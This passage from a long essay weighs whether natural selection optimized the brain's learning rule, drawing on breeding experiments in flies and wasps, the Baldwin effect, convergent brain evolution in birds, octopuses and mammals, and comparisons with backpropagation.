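The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is much of a pattern, or that evolution explains it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. Computer vision also fits the paradox badly, because sight is one of the oldest skills, yet computer vision improved dramatically from about 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan also suspects that abstract reasoning depends on older abilities such as common sense and can't be learned separately. He wrote that AI was still far from replacing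 experts in open-ended scientific research. The proofs have made that view out of date in parts of mathematics, but mathematics is unusual because a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

Differences in training data may also explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in robotics. AI systems learned mathematics from centuries of written definitions, methods and worked proofs, which they did not have to invent, and they read far more of this material than any mathematician could. Robots have no comparable record of the forces and finger movements involved in folding a shirt. Their slower progress may therefore be due to missing data as well as to how well evolution optimized human movement.

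The proofs are strong evidence that human mathematicians performed well below the best possible level, as Moravec's argument implies. They are much weaker evidence of a better learning rule, because the AI systems had much more to learn from than the mathematicians did. A more direct comparison would be to train an AI only on what a student reads and practises by age 25, then ask it to prove something new.

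## When selection acts on learning itself

Most of the evidence about how well selection optimized the brain's learning rule is indirect, because nobody can breed people for learning. But biologists can breed flies, wasps and fish for it, and in several experiments the animals became clearly better at learning within 10 to 20 generations. The populations they came from had therefore been learning less well than their existing genes allowed. This may not be a failure of selection, because better learning could reduce survival or reproduction in other ways.

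### When learning pays

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens pointed out that the value of learning depends on how predictable conditions are within a lifetime and between generations. Suppose a bird that lives for a year eats red and black berries, and one kind is poisonous. If the red ones are always poisonous, an inborn dislike of red is better than learning, because the bird doesn't have to fall ill first. If the poisonous colour changes from year to year, the bird needs to learn. If it changes every day, learning is useless because past experience doesn't predict which berries are safe. Selection should therefore favour learning where conditions differ between generations but stay fairly stable within a lifetime. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) note in *What are the costs of learning?* that several experiments support this prediction.

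Even where learning is useful, faster learning is not always better, because experience is noisy. Imagine a bee that estimates how much nectar a kind of flower holds, and after each visit moves its estimate part of the way towards the amount it found. If it moves halfway each time, it adjusts to 90% of a lasting change in the average amount within four visits. But individual flowers also vary at random, and the bee's estimate will typically be off by 58% of the standard deviation between flowers. If it moves only a tenth of the way, the typical error falls to 23%, but the same adjustment takes 22 visits. The best speed depends on how often the average changes and how much individual flowers vary.

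The evidence from real bees is mixed. Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka found in 2008 that faster-learning bumblebee colonies brought in more nectar, but Lisa Evans and colleagues found in 2017 that faster-learning individuals collected less over their lives. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) suggests that species differ in how fast they learn and how long they remember because selection has tuned the same basic mechanism to different conditions.

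*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) lists other drawbacks of learning. A learner starts as a novice, and some young birds die because they are not yet good at finding food. Processing and storing information takes energy. An animal must also grow and maintain the nerve tissue that learning requires, even if it never learns anything useful.

### How learning can guide evolution

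Learning can also change the course of evolution. What an animal learns does not alter the genes it passes on, but its ability to learn affects which genes are useful. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that behaviour animals first had to learn could become inborn this way, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect.

Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated the idea with a deliberately extreme simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism has 20 possible connections in its brain. Only one arrangement of the 20 is useful, and getting 19 right is no better than getting none right. Each connection has a gene with three alleles. One allele makes the connection right from birth, another makes it wrong from birth, and the third provides a switch that the organism can set for itself. The population has 1,000 members, and at the start half of the alleles are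 switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong.

An organism learns by setting all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and it stops if it finds the useful arrangement. If it does so on trial g, its fitness is

1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000).

An organism born with the right arrangement has a fitness of 20, one that finds it on trial 500 has a fitness of 10.5, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1.

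Without learning, evolution would have to find one arrangement out of about a million with no sign of getting closer. An organism that can learn, and has ten right connections and ten switches, has only 1,024 settings to try and about a 62% chance of finding the right one within its lifetime. If it does, it has more offspring, which inherit its genes but not its settings. Organisms with fewer switches tend to succeed sooner, so alleles that set connections correctly from birth spread. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a population that could learn found the useful arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while a population that could not learn never found it.

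However, many of the switches remained. An organism with one switch left needs only two trials on average, so its fitness is only about 0.2% below that of an organism born with everything right. Learning hides most of the genetic difference between them from selection.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation therefore showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To test whether the learned arrangement would become inborn, they reran the simulation many times until all the organisms had the same genes. With learning, the fully inborn arrangement took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of about 2,000 generations. They estimate that without learning it would take over in about 9 runs out of 100 million. It would have taken over more often if organisms had been allowed about 256 trials instead of 1,000, because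 easy learning hides more of the genetic differences. But when Fontanari and Santos let the number of trials evolve, selection did not settle on the number that would have helped most.

Fruit flies show both effects. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki describes a 2004 experiment in which he and Frederic Mery bred some flies to lay their eggs on orange jelly and others on pineapple jelly. Some lines could also learn which jelly to choose, because the researchers first put bitter quinine in the other one. With the opportunity to learn, an inborn preference for orange evolved more slowly, but one for pineapple evolved faster.

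Kawecki's tentative explanation is that the effect of learning depended on the flies' initial preferences. The flies already laid about 57% of their eggs on orange, and learning would have brought those with a weak preference for it closer to those with a strong one, so the genetic differences between them mattered less. The flies laid only about 40% of their eggs on pineapple, and those with the weakest bias against it would have been the most likely to try it and learn that it was better, so learning made small genetic differences matter more.

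The Baldwin effect offers another way around a fitness valley, because it makes an incomplete design useful. But this requires the animal to try out the missing parts during its lifetime and recognise when they work. A fly can try laying eggs on pineapple, but it can't try out a new chemical signal in its synapses and keep the signal if it improves learning. The effect can therefore help evolution find better inborn behaviour and wiring, but probably does little to help evolution find a learning rule with new parts.

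### Breeding animals to learn

Mery and Kawecki began their best-known experiment with 2,000 fruit flies from Basel. They set up eight lines to breed for learning and eight control lines, with 150 adults per generation in each. For three hours, the flies in the learning lines could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. For the next six hours, they had the same choice without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit would not have helped.

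At first, the flies showed no sign of learning in this test. From about generation 15, those in the learning lines consistently avoided the jelly that had been bitter. Mery estimates that by generation 23 their better learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage under the conditions of the experiment. A single 45-minute training session was enough to change where the selected flies laid their eggs, while the control flies needed a total of 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. The selected flies still remembered three hours later, whereas the control flies had forgotten within two. After 315 minutes of training, both groups did equally well.

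The improvement extended beyond fruit and egg-laying. Kawecki reports that the same flies were better at learning to avoid a smell that the researchers had paired with violent shaking. Selection seems to have improved a fairly general ability to learn what to avoid.

This made the flies weaker competitors for scarce food as larvae, before they could benefit from learning where to lay eggs. Mery put ten eggs from each line in a tube with ten from a standard laboratory strain and very little yeast. Kawecki reports that control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their tubes, while flies from the learning lines made up about 55% in theirs. With plenty of yeast, there was no clear difference. In another test, daily training reduced the number of eggs laid by the learning lines but not by the controls.

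The better learners also aged faster. Females lived 15% shorter lives than controls, and males 10% shorter. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that the trade-off also held in reverse, since flies from lines that had evolved long lives learned almost 40% less well when young. Kawecki adds that flies bred to survive on poor food also became worse at learning. A harmful allele that spread by chance in the learning lines could explain their weak larvae or short lives, but not why lines bred for something else became worse at learning.

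Selection can also change what an animal learns most easily. Rats readily learn to avoid a taste that preceded sickness, but not a light or sound that did. Biologists call such biases prepared learning. *Origins of Knowledge* reviews an experiment on how they evolve, in which Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens paired a bad taste with a colour or a smell for 40 generations of fruit flies. They varied whether colour or smell was the more reliable guide. Dunlap's university, UMSL (2014), reports that some populations evolved to learn better about smells than colours and others the reverse, as the researchers had predicted. Such biases can let an animal inherit part of what it would otherwise have to learn.

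Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size rather than learning ability. They reported in 2013 that after two generations, the brains of the large-brained lines were about 9% larger for their body size than those of the small-brained lines. Large-brained females did better on a test of telling two symbols from four. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether this one test showed better cognition. Even if it did, the improvement may have come from more brain tissue rather than a better way of learning.

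A wasp experiment found much smaller drawbacks to selecting for better learning. Liefting's team studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. The wasps spent an hour with pupae on blue or yellow paper, then chose between the two colours a day later. In each of four lines, the researchers bred from females that chose the colour where they had found pupae. After ten generations, the share of correct choices had risen from about 62% to 67%, although both figures have wide margins of error.

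The team found no significant difference between these wasps and controls in lifespan, body fat, size, number of eggs or how well different kinds of memory worked. The team could still have missed a moderate cost, because the best estimate was that the better learners died at a rate 22% higher than the controls, with a margin of error from 12% lower to 69% higher. After 22 more generations without selection, the wasps still learned better than the controls, but less well than related lines that the researchers still selected occasionally. Liefting and colleagues take this slow decline as a sign of a small cost.

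Selection for better learning sometimes fails. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained flies to associate a smell with sugar and bred only from those that chose the right smell both soon afterwards and four hours later. After ten generations, the selected flies were no better at learning or remembering than controls. Heritability was only about 0.07 for learning and 0.10 for memory, so by the breeder's equation, very little of the selected parents' advantage would pass to their offspring. The experiment did change how readily the flies climbed the maze, which was much more heritable. A single choice between two smells is a poor measure of how well a fly learns, which may explain the low heritability of learning. Kawecki also mentions an earlier failure, in which his laboratory selected flies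 for avoiding a smell paired with shaking.

### Why wild animals had not already improved

The successful experiments are a reason to doubt that natural selection failed to find better learning in wild flies. Fifteen generations of selection in a laboratory made flies better learners through small changes in the frequencies of alleles already present in the wild population. Wild flies have had much more time than that, so if better learning of this kind had increased the number of offspring in the wild, it would probably have spread long ago.

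Wild flies may learn well short of what their genes allow because better learning has drawbacks. In the laboratory, remembering the bitter jelly brought a 15% advantage. In the wild, flies often lay their eggs on small patches of food that soon run out, and larvae from the learning lines did much worse when food was scarce. The advantage of better learning may be too small to make up for this harm. If so, selection has struck a good balance for the conditions in which the flies live.

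Another experiment suggests that selection through competition for mates helps maintain learning in flies. The New York Times (2014) reports that Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies, which normally compete for mates, to be monogamous. After a few dozen generations, the flies were worse at learning.

Trade-offs may be only part of the explanation, because some of the genetic variation in learning probably consists of mildly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. Breeding the best learners would remove some of these mutations without making the animals worse at anything else, which could help explain why the wasps improved with so little apparent loss in other traits. If so, wild animals fall somewhat short of the best version of their existing learning rule because new mutations keep damaging it, a shortfall that a designer could avoid.

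Hungry larvae and early ageing are not problems for an engineer building an AI, who can also supply far more energy than an animal can find. A machine could also make its early mistakes in simulation, where they do little harm. But some of the drawbacks affect any learner. A machine that adjusts too much after each experience will mistake noise for a real change, as the bee does. Prepared learning can also cause problems for machines, because a bias that speeds up learning in one environment can slow it down in another.

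The experiments also suggest that removing the costs would bring only moderate gains from the existing rule. The selected flies needed between a third and a fifth as much training as the controls to show a clear effect, which is far short of a gain of several orders of magnitude. With enough training, both groups performed equally well. But the experiments could not show what an entirely different learning rule would achieve, because the breeders worked with existing variation.

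### Two levels of optimization

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats selection and learning as two optimizers, one inside the other. If a business owner's only feedback were whether the business went bankrupt, the owner could learn very little from a bankruptcy about which of millions of decisions were bad. Selection has the same difficulty with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a system helped or harmed the result.

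Learning uses much more feedback than selection does. Food, pain and surprise often follow an action within seconds, so the brain can change long before the animal dies or reproduces. But this feedback can be misleading. For example, an animal that likes sweet things may learn to eat too many of them. Selection is much slower, but because it acts on reproduction itself, it can eventually correct the tastes and fears that guide learning.

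Gwern gives an example from AI. In 2018 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 AI players on a video game in which teams capture each other's flags. Each player learned from events within the game, such as capturing a flag. An outer process replaced players that performed badly with altered copies of better ones, and the changes included how much reward each event gave. Winning was the real goal, but a single win or loss gives little information about any one action. The rewards for events provided much more feedback, and the outer process kept them linked to winning.

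Better credit assignment can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. Gwern cites a comparison on video games in which an evolutionary method needed three to ten times as much play as methods that calculate how each connection in the network affected the player's choices. Another program, which also learned to predict the consequences of its actions, could learn to balance a pole in about 10 attempts, while standard methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. Adding prediction requires much more computation, so the program could not be used on much harder problems.

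In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope estimates how much faster learning is than evolution. A brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution takes one step. Pope calculates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

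These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many updates a brain makes per second and the share that culture preserves is a guess. An update is also a very different step from a generation of selection, which can change the frequencies of thousands of alleles at once. But the difference is also huge when measured in bits. The 4 billion bits that a person might absorb by the age of 20 are 200,000 times the 20,000 bits that selection could add, at most, in one generation of the 10,000 offspring considered earlier. Much of what the person absorbs has no lasting use, though, while a good allele may stay useful for millions of years.

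Most of the optimization behind an adult's skills therefore happens during life. Selection only had to produce a brain that could learn to play chess or prove a theorem. A slow outer optimizer can produce a fast and powerful inner one, so the slowness of evolution is poor evidence that human brains learn badly. Pope also thinks the brain is probably a stronger optimizer than evolution per step.

A brain acquires skills within a lifetime, but it probably cannot do much to redesign the basic learning rule that produces them. It may adjust how fast it learns, but new molecular machinery has to come from genetic change. Each lifetime tests the rule on an enormous number of experiences, yet selection responds only to the number of surviving offspring. An engineer, by contrast, can measure learning directly and compare two rules on the same tasks from the same starting point.

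Mery and Kawecki similarly strengthened selection by making a fly's contribution to the next generation depend heavily on one test of memory. The flies evolved within 15 generations, but only to learn faster and remember for longer, which may not have required a new kind of learning rule.

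## What similar intelligence in birds, cephalopods and mammals shows

Breeders can only work with the variation within one species, but distantly related animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve different ways of learning. Separate lineages can also evolve similar traits, which biologists call convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both have streamlined bodies because that shape moves easily through water. If crows, octopuses and apes have likewise evolved the same way of learning, it may be close to the best one available.

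The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that evolution explored designs for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and kept finding similar solutions in distant lineages. He argues that because engineers then rediscovered those solutions as artificial neural networks, a dramatically better approach is unlikely to exist. This conclusion follows only if the lineages independently evolved the same way of learning, not just similar behaviour, and did not share a limitation that kept all of them from a better design.

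### Clever animals with very different brains

Ravens plan ahead, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Neuroanatomists once thought birds acted mostly by reflex because they have no neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that young ravens did about as well as adult great apes on tests of quantities, causes and social skills, which were adapted from a set made for primates.

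Bird brains are small but densely packed with neurons. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports counts of up to 3.14 billion for parrots and 2.17 billion for songbirds.

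Octopuses unscrew jars, escape from tanks and carry shells as shields. They have about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal, so their intelligence evolved much more independently of ours than that of birds did.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of a common best design than they appear. Researchers chose to study these animals because they are clever, which partly explains why their abilities look similar. The neuron counts are even evidence against such a design. Apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, roughly ten to twenty times as many as any songbird in the survey. If ravens really match apes, a brain could do what an ape's does with far fewer neurons. But the gap is smaller in the forebrain, where crows and parrots have an unusually large share of their neurons,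 and apes may use their extra neurons for abilities the tests did not measure.

### The same wiring in flies, octopuses and people

Better evidence of convergence comes from a wiring plan in which a modest number of input fibres connect to a much larger number of small cells, and a few large cells read out the result. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* notes this plan in many distantly related organisms. The human cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has it, and so does the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells. In an octopus's vertical lobe, which it needs for long-term memory, about 1.8 million fibres connect to 25 million small cells, which converge on far fewer large ones.

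The extra cells make some things easier to learn. Suppose a fly should approach smell A or smell B, but avoid the two together. An output cell that only adds up its inputs cannot do this, because if A and B each push it towards approach, both together push it harder. If another cell fires only when both smells are present, the output cell can give A and B a weight of +1 each and the combination a weight of −2, so either smell alone scores 1 and both together score 0. With enough small cells that each respond to a different mixture, the output cell can learn a wide range of rules by adjusting its own connections.

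In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated how many inputs each small cell should have to maximize the number of independent ways in which the cells' activity varies. This number is low if each cell has only one input, because many cells are then copies of one another, and also if each has too many, because the cells then share most of their inputs and tend to fire together. The calculated optimum was close to the observed numbers, about four inputs per cell in the cerebellum and seven in the fruit fly. There are nearly 100 million ways to choose seven of the fly's roughly 50 types of smell input, far more than its 2,000 or so small cells need. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* reports that a small number of inputs is also best across a range of other tasks.

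This is one of the clearest signs that selection tuned a learning circuit well, but the best wiring depends on how the circuit learns. Litwin-Kumar's team assumed that the small cells' incoming connections do not learn from errors. When the team let those connections learn from errors, dense wiring became better. Four inputs may be the best number for a circuit with a limited learning rule, but that is not evidence that the rule itself is the best.

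The number of inputs per cell is also quite different in other animals. In locusts, each of the equivalent cells has about 400 inputs out of a possible 800. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* explains that connecting to half of the available inputs gives the largest number of combinations. *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System* compares this with a connection rate of about 5% in fruit flies and simulates the conditions under which each arrangement helps. In 2023, Flavie Bidel and colleagues mapped part of an octopus's vertical lobe and found that nearly 90% of its cells have a single input from the incoming fibres.

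Octopuses and cuttlefish also store memories at different points in the brain structure they both inherited. In 2011 Tal Shomrat and colleagues reported that lasting changes occur where the fibres meet the small cells in octopuses, but where the small cells meet the large ones in cuttlefish. The shared wiring plan is therefore poor evidence of a shared learning rule.

### Learning from surprise

Mammals and insects both seem to learn from the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. This prediction error is

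δ = r − V,

where r is the reward and V is the prediction. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that it explains the activity of monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine. These neurons fire in a burst when a monkey gets unexpected juice. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, they respond to the light instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, their activity drops.

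Learning from prediction errors has a side effect called blocking. An animal that already expects water after a certain smell learns little about a visual pattern added to the smell, because the water is no surprise. Psychologists discovered blocking in rats, and Kanta Terao and colleagues demonstrated it in crickets in 2015. But Björn Brembs and Martin Heisenberg looked for it in fruit flies in 2001 and did not find it, so insects may not all learn this way.

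The mechanism differs too. Dopamine usually strengthens recently active connections in the mammalian striatum but weakens them in the fly's mushroom body. A fly can still learn to approach a rewarded smell, because the weakened connections favour avoidance. Prediction errors are probably a good learning signal, since distant lineages and engineers all use them. But a prediction error doesn't solve credit assignment, and two learning rules that use the same error could differ greatly in how well they solve it.

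### How separately birds and mammals evolved their forebrains

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. In both, information from the senses passes through three kinds of neuron in the pallium, a region of the forebrain that includes the mammalian neocortex. One kind receives the signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued in 1969 that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the two groups evolved it separately.

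Three studies in *Science* addressed the dispute in 2025. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tracked when and where the neurons form in chick, mouse and gecko embryos. In one chick circuit, the receiving neurons form first, but in mice they form after other cortical neurons. The chick circuit also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mainly produces smell areas and part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. In geckos, one circuit forms in the same order as in mice and another in the same order as in chicks.

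*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in individual cells and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neurons (which quieten other cells) with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons have diverged, except in the region around the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) examined the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found strong similarities between the inhibitory neurons of birds and mammals, and varying similarity between their excitatory neurons.

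Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, although they cannot rule out a common origin. They speculate that the circuits ended up alike because this arrangement is efficient. Quanta Magazine reported that experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to right.

Even if the circuits did evolve separately, the studies don't show how synapses change with experience, because they compare only how brains grow and which genes their cells use. Birds and mammals also did not converge on one layout for the rest of the brain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

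### Cannell's case for a near-optimal brain

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) argues that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits are innate. Much of the evidence comes from brain regions that take on new functions. In 2000, researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which became able to process vision, although not quite as well as normal visual cortex. Some blind people who navigate by echoes use their visual cortex to interpret them.

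A commenter on the essay objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to some of them causes specific problems such as being unable to recognise faces, and that many mammals can do complex things from birth. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also damages whatever it has learned, and that animals with small brains and short lives have less to gain from learning. Both accounts contain some truth, but a general learner may still be inefficient, which would leave headroom for improvement. A cortex that can learn to see or hear might still need far more experience than a better learner would.

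*Brain Efficiency* (2022) is mostly about energy, space and speed, but in it Cannell also argues that brains and deep learning systems are both "already in the optimal broad asymptotic complexity class" for learning. A complexity class describes how fast the resources needed for a task grow as the task gets harder, ignoring constant factors. In Cannell's argument, a learner with enough memory for M models can test them all at each step, and each new bit of evidence rules out about half. It can replace those with new ones, so in T steps it can test about M × T models. If good models are spread evenly among the possible ones, errors should fall as a power of the computation spent on training. Deep learning systems improve in this way, and Cannell infers that brains do too.

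Two learners in such a class can still perform very differently. If error follows a power law in computation with an exponent of −0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much computation, but with an exponent of −0.2 it takes only 32 times as much. Two learners would also be in the same class if one needed a thousandth as much computation as the other at every level of error. The assumption that good models are evenly spread also matters, because a better learning algorithm might be one that concentrates its search where good models are likely to be.

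Cannell also points out that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains with roughly similar numbers of neurons in the neocortex, about 20 billion in humans, 6 billion in elephants and 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales. All three lineages have lifespans of 40 years or more. Cannell estimates that a human brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits, about as much as a person takes in over a lifetime, and thinks this is probably not a coincidence. If so, a much larger brain would have little information to fill its extra capacity. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second implies instead that the brain already has far more capacity than a person could fill.

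Whales have no rigid pelvis for a baby's head to pass through, so difficult births cannot have limited brain size in all three lineages. The need for food or the delays in long connections could have limited it, whatever learning rule the brains used. The numbers also differ by a factor of six, and elephants have most of their roughly 250 billion neurons in the cerebellum. The pattern suggests that very large brains bring diminishing returns in an animal's lifetime, but it doesn't show that the learning algorithm had stopped improving.

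In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) accepts part of Cannell's view. He considers the universal learning machine a good starting point for understanding the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, but not the brainstem and hypothalamus, which contain many small evolved mechanisms. He does not see why efficiency in energy or space would show that only one good algorithm exists, since a very different algorithm might approach the same physical limits. AI could also use fast serial processors to run algorithms that brains cannot, much as a pocket calculator lets a person do things they otherwise could not.

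Even so, Byrnes suspects that only one kind of learning algorithm is practical for human-level AI. One reason is that AI researchers have sometimes invented a method, such as learning from prediction errors, and later found evidence of it in the brain. Neural networks are weaker evidence, because engineers took the basic idea from neuroscience.

Byrnes also cites the fast Fourier transform, a way of splitting a signal into its frequencies that mathematicians invented independently several times. For a million measurements, it takes roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, and nobody has found a much faster method for signals in general. In this case, the algorithm that people kept discovering was also a very good one. But mathematicians could try any procedure they could write down, whereas evolution could only modify the brains animals already had.

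### Shared ancestors and shared limits

Separate lineages can also start with many of the same parts. Biologists speak of deep homology when organs that evolved separately use genes or cell types from a common ancestor. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, but both build them using versions of an ancient gene called Pax6. Dopamine and the basic machinery of synapses are both older than the split between insects, octopuses and vertebrates. In 2010 Raju Tomer and colleagues found that a marine worm's mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium express much the same combination of genes as they develop, and proposed that both descend from one ancient structure.

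Shared ancestry matters most for comparisons between birds and mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that the cerebellum develops in the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals, which suggests that they all inherited it from a common ancestor. All vertebrates also have basal ganglia, which help select actions and learn from reward. Much of the learning machinery in a raven and a chimpanzee may therefore have evolved only once. That leaves perhaps three fairly independent cases, in vertebrates, insects and cephalopods.

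Convergence among three lineages is good evidence against better designs that small steps could easily reach, but almost no evidence against designs on the far side of a deep fitness valley. If each lineage had an even chance of finding a better design, all three would miss it about 13% of the time. If a valley reduced each lineage's chance to 1%, all three would miss it 97% of the time, and even ten lineages would miss it 90% of the time.

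Moravec's comparison with flight also applies to convergence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flapping wings, probably because muscles pull back and forth and each stage between gliding and flapping was useful. Aircraft instead have fixed wings and a separate engine. Flapping may still be close to the best an animal can do. Similarly, if separate lineages did evolve similar learning rules, those rules may be close to the best for neurons but much worse than what a machine could use.

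### Denser and cheaper neurons in birds

Birds also have neurons that use less energy, an apparent advantage that mammals never acquired. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured energy use in pigeon brains. They note that energy use per neuron appears to be fixed across mammals. If human neurons used as little energy as a pigeon's, the human brain would use about 172 kilocalories a day instead of 516, and a hominid living on an ape's diet could have spent nearly an hour and a half less each day feeding.

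Birds' neurons use less glucose than mammals' partly because they are smaller, but von Eugen says in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that the difference is too large for size to be the only reason. Body temperature may also contribute. Birds are usually a few degrees warmer than mammals, and warmth reduces the energy needed for each nerve impulse because the ion channels that produce it close faster. But warm neurons also fire more often. In 2012 Yuguo Yu and colleagues found that total energy use in their model was lowest between 37 and 42°C, a range that includes the body temperatures of both people and most birds. Temperature alone is therefore unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

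Birds may also get less computation from each neuron. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the pyramidal neurons that provide long connections in mammals, and so need more cells to do the same computation. If a bird needed three neurons to do the work of one mammalian neuron, the energy saving would disappear. Nobody has measured this ratio, but ravens' performance suggests it is not that high, since they have far fewer neurons than apes.

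It is also uncertain how birds came to have such dense brains. The University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* suggests that flight favoured light brains. Medical Xpress' *Research gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016) mentions the alternative that dense packing is ancestral and that mammals departed from it. Mammals could evolve denser packing, as the small neurons of primates show, but they never matched parrots and songbirds.

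The energy use of neurons is a useful test of how large an improvement selection can fail to produce, although it is not itself a learning rule. Large-brained hominids who were short of food would have benefited greatly from neurons that used a third of the energy, but they did not evolve them. Such neurons might have done less work or had some other drawback in a mammal. If not, selection failed to produce a large improvement for millions of years because no series of small steps led to it, and it could have failed to produce a better learning rule for the same reason.

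## The brain's learning rule beside those found by engineers and machine search

Nobody fully knows the brain's learning rule, but neuroscientists know a good deal about what synapses can and cannot do. This makes it possible to compare the brain's rule with the rules engineers use and with rules that computers have found by trial and error. The computer searches also test what a weak optimizer can find, because some of them work much as natural selection does.

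### Backpropagation on a small network

In a network, credit assignment means working out which connections should change. When a child mispronounces a word, only some of the brain's 100 trillion synapses caused the error, and the sound of the word doesn't show which. A learner could change one connection at a time and check whether the result improved, but that would take as many trials as there are connections. Most modern AI uses backpropagation, which calculates the effect of every connection at once and takes about twice the computation of running the network.

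Suppose an input neuron with an activity of 1 connects to two hidden neurons. The connection strengths are 0.5 and 1, so the hidden neurons have activities of 0.5 and 1. They connect to an output neuron with strengths of 2 and −1. The output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, but the right answer is 1, so the error is 1.

Call the input x, the activity of a hidden neuron h, the error e and the size of the learning step η. Backpropagation changes the strength v of a hidden neuron's connection to the output, and the strength w of its connection from the input, by

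Δv = η e h and Δw = η e v x.

With η = 0.1, the two connections to the output become 2.05 and −0.9, and the two earlier ones become 0.7 and 0.9. The output rises to about 0.63, so one step removes more than 60% of the error. The earlier connections had the same input, but one had to strengthen and the other weaken because v is positive for one hidden neuron and negative for the other. Broadcasting to the whole network that its output was too low could not have produced these opposite changes.

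### What cells make difficult

A synapse changes in response to the two neurons it joins and to chemicals such as dopamine, which reach many synapses at once. Under backpropagation, the change in an earlier synapse would also depend on v, the strength of a different synapse at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon. Axons normally carry signals in only one direction, so there is no obvious way for information about v to get back to the earlier synapse. Francis Crick raised this objection in 1989.

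Learning from sequences of events is harder still. Engineers store the activity of every neuron at every step, then work backwards through the record to find how a decision ten seconds ago led to a mistake now. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues find it much harder to see how the cortex could do this (*Backpropagation and the brain*, 2020). They suspect that it uses approximations, such as a fading trace of recent activity at each synapse. Such traces may be short, since Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine enlarged active synapses in the mouse striatum only if it arrived within about two seconds of the activity.

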